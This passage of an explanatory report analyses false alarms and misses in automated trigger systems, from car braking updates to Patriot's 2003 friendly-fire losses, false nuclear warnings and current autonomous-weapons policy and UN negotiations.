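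### When a fix adds misses

Suppose the designer in the earlier worked example raises the threshold from 3.42 to 3.88 after complaints. False alarms fall from 31 to 5 per event, so complaints drop sharply. Nobody complains about the misses, although they rise from 5.7% to 13.2%.

Counting correct activations is a weak check. If the system used to act correctly 1,000 times a year, it would now do so about 920 times, a drop that chance alone could almost explain. Running the old and new thresholds on the same recordings is far more sensitive. Of 1,000 real events, about 75 would trigger action only under the old threshold, and engineers could examine each one.

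A fix can also make the system act too late. As calculated earlier, a car travelling at 108 km/h that starts braking a tenth of a second too late can still hit the obstacle at 28 km/h. If the log records only whether the car braked, this case can't be distinguished from a correct activation, so the comparison must include the time at which braking starts and the speed at impact.

Hyundai retuned the activation timing and the distance to the vehicle ahead to match drivers' expectations. Its filing gives no figures for how much later the cars now brake or how many collisions they fail to avoid. Repeating the FMVSS 127 collision tests with the old and new software would provide some of these figures.

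A system can also miss more emergencies because it switches itself off more often. A service bulletin from Kenworth describes an update that made a Bendix radar system more sensitive to snow and ice on the sensor. When the system detects snow or ice, it notifies the driver and disables itself. If it is off for 2% of the distance driven, and emergencies are three times as common over that distance because the roads are slippery, it will be off in nearly 6% of emergencies. To estimate the actual share, the manufacturer has to log how far vehicles drive with the system disabled, and in what weather.

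## Systems whose action is the use of force

Armed forces that let sensors trigger a weapon have far less data for correcting the trigger rule than carmakers have for a braking rule, which can draw on millions of ordinary journeys. A single false activation can also kill the people the weapon is meant to protect.

### Target profiles

A target profile is the set of sensor conditions under which a weapon applies force. Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons, proposed using target profiles as a basis for regulation in a 2019 paper by Richard Moyes. A person using a gun or an ordinary bomb decides where and when force will occur, but a person using a mine, some guided missiles or a missile-defence system specifies only what kind of thing to target, and the sensor readings determine the exact place and time.

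A target profile is therefore a trigger rule that describes measurements rather than the target itself. Many mines respond to weight, certain torpedoes to sound, and some anti-armour weapons to the shape of a heat source. A commander may intend to attack an enemy tank with a weapon that can detect only a hot engine. Narrowing the profile excludes more things that nobody meant to attack, but it also makes the weapon miss more real targets.

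How much this gap matters depends on the surroundings. Suppose a profile matches 90% of enemy armoured vehicles and 2% of civilian ones. In a desert with 50 armoured vehicles and 10 civilian ones, it matches 45 armoured vehicles and probably no civilian ones. On a road used by 5 armoured vehicles and 2,000 civilian ones, it matches four or five armoured vehicles and 40 civilian ones, so about nine in ten matches are wrong. The longer the weapon stays active, the more civilian vehicles pass it.

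Some legal distinctions have no reliable sensor pattern. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross, separates objects that are military by nature, such as warships, from those that become military through their use. A truck carrying ammunition may look exactly like one carrying flour. A person's status can also change within seconds. For instance, once a soldier surrenders, the law forbids attacking them.

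### Why the error rates are hard to establish

Weapons tests seldom include enough trials to show that wrongful engagements are rare. If a system encounters friendly aircraft 100 times without wrongly engaging any, the upper bound on its error rate is still 3%. At that rate, there would be about 300 wrongful engagements in 10,000 friendly flights.

Detection rates are no easier to measure, because real attacks are rare and the enemy changes tactics. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires American weapons to work against adversaries who adapt. Testers can imitate such an adversary, but only with tactics they think of themselves.

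Wartime records can also hide errors. A target destroyed behind enemy lines is hard to inspect, so a unit may count a strike on a civilian vehicle as a success. Such mistakes make the false-alarm rate look lower than it is.

Monitoring after deployment is therefore important, and the directive requires it. The US Government Accountability Office surveyed officials on ten military AI projects, not all of them weapons. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials on three of the ten projects didn't know whether their project would have continuous monitoring once in use. Some of the projects were at an early stage, which may partly explain this.

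### The Patriot losses of 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system that uses radar to track aircraft and missiles and can engage them with little human input. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22–23 March. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's 2004 summary of the inquiry, the Patriot computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The classification criteria were broad because they had to cover such missiles from all over the world. The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the threat from Iraq.

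The battery also sent the aircraft a coded radio identification signal. A friendly aircraft's equipment replies to this signal automatically, but the battery received no reply. The inquiry thought the most likely reason was a power failure in the Tornado's identification equipment, and the airmen probably had no warning of it.

An object's failure to answer is weaker evidence that it is a missile than it seems. Suppose friendly aircraft outnumber enemy missiles by 4,000 to 1, and 5% of them fail to answer, while missiles never answer. A missile is then 20 times as likely to be silent as a friendly aircraft (a likelihood ratio of 20), but a silent object is still 200 times as likely to be a friendly aircraft as a missile. If the flight-path criteria match every missile and 1% of friendly aircraft, whether or not they answer, a silent object that matches the criteria is still twice as likely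 to be a friendly aircraft as a missile.

The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. Their training had concentrated on recognising generic threats rather than spotting false alarms. They also lacked the wider picture of the airspace because the battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. They fired, though the inquiry thought that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

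In this case, people did only what a preset rule would have done. They had little information besides the computer's classification and the missing answer. Their confirmation was not independent, because it relied on the same inputs as the computer.

On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq. US Central Command's investigation found that the system had misclassified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original Directive 3000.09, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that a commander ordered the launchers to be ready in response to an apparent missile. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired without a further human decision. If this account is right, the commander could have prevented the launch but did not realise the order would cause it.

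People also misread sensor warnings during the same war. Between the two losses, an American F-16 pilot received a warning that a radar had locked on to the aircraft. The pilot fired at the radar, which belonged to a Patriot battery, but nobody was hurt.

In 2005, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance. It found that Patriot batteries had engaged all nine enemy ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas, with eight confirmed successes and one probable. In the same period, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The Board found that the system's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack better than airspace crowded with friendly aircraft. It also criticised the identification equipment, which had already performed poorly in exercises, and the weak exchange of information between units.

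Two losses in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000. But if we count only the nine missiles and these two aircraft, 18% of the targets were friendly. The per-sortie rate is uncertain, with 95% bounds of about one in 115,000 and one in 6,500, and it also counts sorties that did not pass near a Patriot. There is even less data on detection, so engaging nine missiles out of nine is consistent with a miss rate of up to 28%.

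The Board recommended more operator involvement and changes to the software, displays and training. The British findings explain why all of these were necessary, since an operator with the same data as the computer and one minute to decide will usually agree with it.

### False nuclear warnings in 1979, 1980 and 1983

In the nuclear cases, people had more time and could check the warning against other information. None of these warning systems could launch missiles by itself, but a warning on the displays led staff to start preparing for war.

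On 9 November 1979, the displays at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air-defence command, showed a mass Soviet attack. The General Accounting Office, which investigates for Congress, reported in 1981 that test data had entered the live warning system. Fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command aircraft, though he was not aboard. Officers contacted the satellite and radar sites, none of which had detected a missile. NORAD dismissed the warning within about six minutes.

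A rule that acted on the computer's output would have treated the test data as a real attack. The officers bypassed the computer and checked the original sensors. Engineers could program that check too, but only if they expected a fault between the sensors and the displays.

On 3 June 1980, and again three days later, displays at several American command posts showed incoming missiles in numbers that kept changing. Bomber crews started their engines. Duty officers noticed that the numbers followed no sensible pattern and differed between command posts, and the sensor sites reported no missiles. A report by Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater that October traced the false warnings to a faulty chip worth less than a dollar. NORAD tested its communication links by constantly sending messages that reported zero missiles, and the chip had replaced some of the zeros with twos.

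These figures would have passed a simple threshold on the number of missiles, but the officers asked whether the figures made sense as an attack. A check code on each message could also have exposed the fault, provided the computer calculated the code before the data reached the chip.

The Soviet warning of 26 September 1983 is harder to assess, because most of the public account comes from later interviews with the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov. A new satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. He told *The Washington Post* in 1999 that he distrusted the new system and did not expect the United States to start a nuclear war with only five missiles. Soviet ground radars later detected no missiles. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds apparently caused the false alarm.

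Petrov used a base rate and an idea of what a real attack would look like, neither of which was part of the satellite's detection rule. His judgement was right, but the same reasoning might have led him to dismiss a small attack or an accidental launch, and he later said he had been far from certain. Another officer with the same data might have passed the warning on as genuine.

These cases give a rough idea of how common false warnings were. Hart and Goldwater counted 147 occasions between January 1979 and June 1980 when American staff had to evaluate a possible threat, and none was an attack. The cases can't be used to calculate a detection rate, because no nuclear missile attack has ever occurred.

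### Requiring two kinds of sensor

American missile-warning staff look for confirmation from two independent kinds of sensor, a practice called dual phenomenology. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a missile's engines, and ground radars detect the missile in flight. Sunlight on clouds can cause a false detection by an infrared satellite but not by a radar.

However, a fault in shared equipment can corrupt both reports, as with ShakeAlert's faulty data link. In the two American cases, the false data arose downstream of the sensors. A rule that counted satellite and radar warnings on the central display could have accepted a simulated attack that included both. Staff got independent evidence only by contacting the sensor sites directly. To get the same protection, a designer has to compare the readings before they enter any shared equipment.

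Confirmation also takes time. A missile fired from another continent arrives in about half an hour, and ground radars may not detect it for the first ten minutes or more. A missile fired from a submarine near the coast may leave too little time for both checks. Retaliating only after an attack has landed would remove much of this time pressure, but the attack might destroy the means of retaliation.

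### Proposals for new rules

The ICRC defines autonomous weapons as those that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. It wants a treaty that prohibits weapons whose functioning and effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain, and weapons that target humans directly. For all others, it wants limits on the type of target and on the area, duration and scale of use. It would allow them only where no civilians or civilian objects are present, and would require effective human supervision with the ability to intervene.

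The user does not know in advance what will match the target profile, so they have to assess the legality of every strike the weapon might make while it is active. Narrow limits keep the number of possible strikes small enough to assess. The ICRC says that militaries already use most such weapons this way, against missiles, radars or warships, in areas without civilians and with an operator who can stop the weapon.

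Article 36 focuses its proposed rules on the profile. It would prohibit systems that can change the conditions under which they apply force, systems whose conditions people cannot effectively understand, and systems that target people. Users of a permitted system would have to understand what falls within the profile, including things they do not intend to attack, and control when and where the system operates.

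Opponents of new bans argue that the law of war already requires attackers to distinguish civilians from military targets, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions. In *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013), the law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman add that a ban would be hard to enforce, because automation advances in small steps, and could rule out weapons that harm fewer civilians. The US government likewise argued at the United Nations in 2018 that automated identification and tracking can make strikes more accurate.

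*Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, also makes a military argument against delay. It points out that most drones depend on a radio link to an operator, which an enemy can jam. It estimates that drones carry out about 80% of strike missions in Ukraine, and argues that American forces should start experimenting with autonomy in exercises now. Its evidence that Russia is ahead is inconsistent, because it says both that nobody has fielded full autonomy on a drone and that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems.

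The Patriot losses show how the proposed rules would work for a defensive system aimed at missiles:

| Proposed rule | Likely effect on the 2003 losses |
|---|---|
| Prohibit weapons that target people | None, because the profiles were for missiles |
| Prohibit systems that change their own profiles | None, because the criteria were preset |
| Allow use only where no civilians are present | None, because the victims were military aircrew |
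| Require effective human supervision | Helpful only with more time or independent information |
| Require users to know what else matches the profile | Could have exposed the overly broad missile criteria |
| Limit the area and duration of use | Helpful if it kept friendly aircraft away from active batteries |

The first three rules address other dangers, so this is not a reason to reject them. The ban on targeting people, for instance, is based on the difficulty of recognising surrender or injury, and the Patriot cases provide no evidence about that. But they show that a system with a fixed, fairly simple profile can still kill the wrong people, so a ban on unpredictable systems would leave an important risk in place. Article 36's requirement comes closest to addressing the fault that the British inquiry found.

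There is good evidence that automation is faster, since people working without computers could not have tracked and intercepted nine ballistic missiles in the time available. The evidence that it is more accurate is weaker, because the Patriot figures include no comparison with a slower system under closer human control. In the nuclear cases, speed would have been harmful, because people discovered the errors during the minutes that a faster system would have saved.

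The incidents are weaker evidence about whether existing law is sufficient, because the law of war mainly protects civilians and people who can no longer fight, not a force's own aircrew. General legal duties do not specify how broad a profile may be, how long a weapon may remain active or what information an operator needs. Supporters of a treaty want common answers to those questions, while opponents prefer to leave them to each state's weapons reviews and safety rules.

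### US Directive 3000.09

Directive 3000.09 is the main American policy on these systems. As of March 2026, the Pentagon had last updated it in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). That version requires systems to be designed so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The directive does not require a person to approve each strike. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* noted that the earlier version neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a "human in the loop". A Pentagon official nevertheless told NOTUS in 2026, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That may describe current practice, but the directive does not guarantee it.

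The 2023 text instead relies on testing and review:

- Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before use.
- A substantial change in the algorithms, targets, surroundings or expected countermeasures requires a new review.
- A weapon that can't complete an attack within the intended time and area must stop or ask an operator for further input.
- The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need.

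The second requirement addresses distribution shift. However, the directive exempts some defensive systems from senior review, including supervised ones that protect bases from sudden or massed attacks by objects such as missiles. A Patriot battery defending an airfield would probably qualify. Ordinary testing rules would still apply, but the 2003 incidents give little reason to treat such systems as low-risk.

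The directive also states that reducing failures does not mean "never engaging targets". Like the cost-based threshold, it accepts some false activations to avoid misses, but it gives no error rate or cost ratio. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, ordered an update to the 2023 version within 90 days, by early September, and a review every year. The Pentagon may already have replaced that version, so anyone applying it should check. CSIS wants the new definition to include software that selects targets and directs other weapons, because the decision to strike may occur in that software rather than in the drone or missile.

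American military doctrine is moving towards less direct human control. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes targeting principles approved in April 2026 under which AI is expected to start actions while people monitor them. An operator monitoring AI must notice an error and intervene in time, which the Patriot crews failed to do.

Congress may put some limits into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a Senate committee draft from June 2026 that would make the "appropriate levels of human judgment" standard a legal requirement. NOTUS notes that the bill doesn't explain what such judgment involves. The draft would also bar the military from letting AI decide whether to use a nuclear weapon. This would preserve the kind of human decision that mattered in 1979 and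 1980, but people would still need an independent way to check the data.

### The UN talks at the end of 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and decides by consensus. On 21 November 2026, its review conference in Geneva agreed to spend two more years developing an international instrument. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that a group of government experts will draft it and recommend whether it should be binding.

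The agreement is therefore neither a treaty nor a mandate to negotiate one. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026, and 163 states in a General Assembly committee had supported negotiations the month before the agreement. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) names the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of binding commitments. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a significant achievement and said a binding instrument was still possible. Campaigners quoted in CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) called the mandate watered down.

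The content of the future rules is also disputed. UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, citing *The Washington Post*, reported in September that the two countries had succeeded in removing several safeguards from the draft. One would have required a person to verify a target selected by AI before a strike. Others would have required systems to operate "predictably" and "reliably".

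Restoring the verification requirement would help only if the person had enough time and independent information, which the crew that shot down the Tornado lacked. "Reliably" would also need a definition, because in 2003 Patriot batteries engaged every missile that threatened a defended area but also shot down two friendly aircraft.
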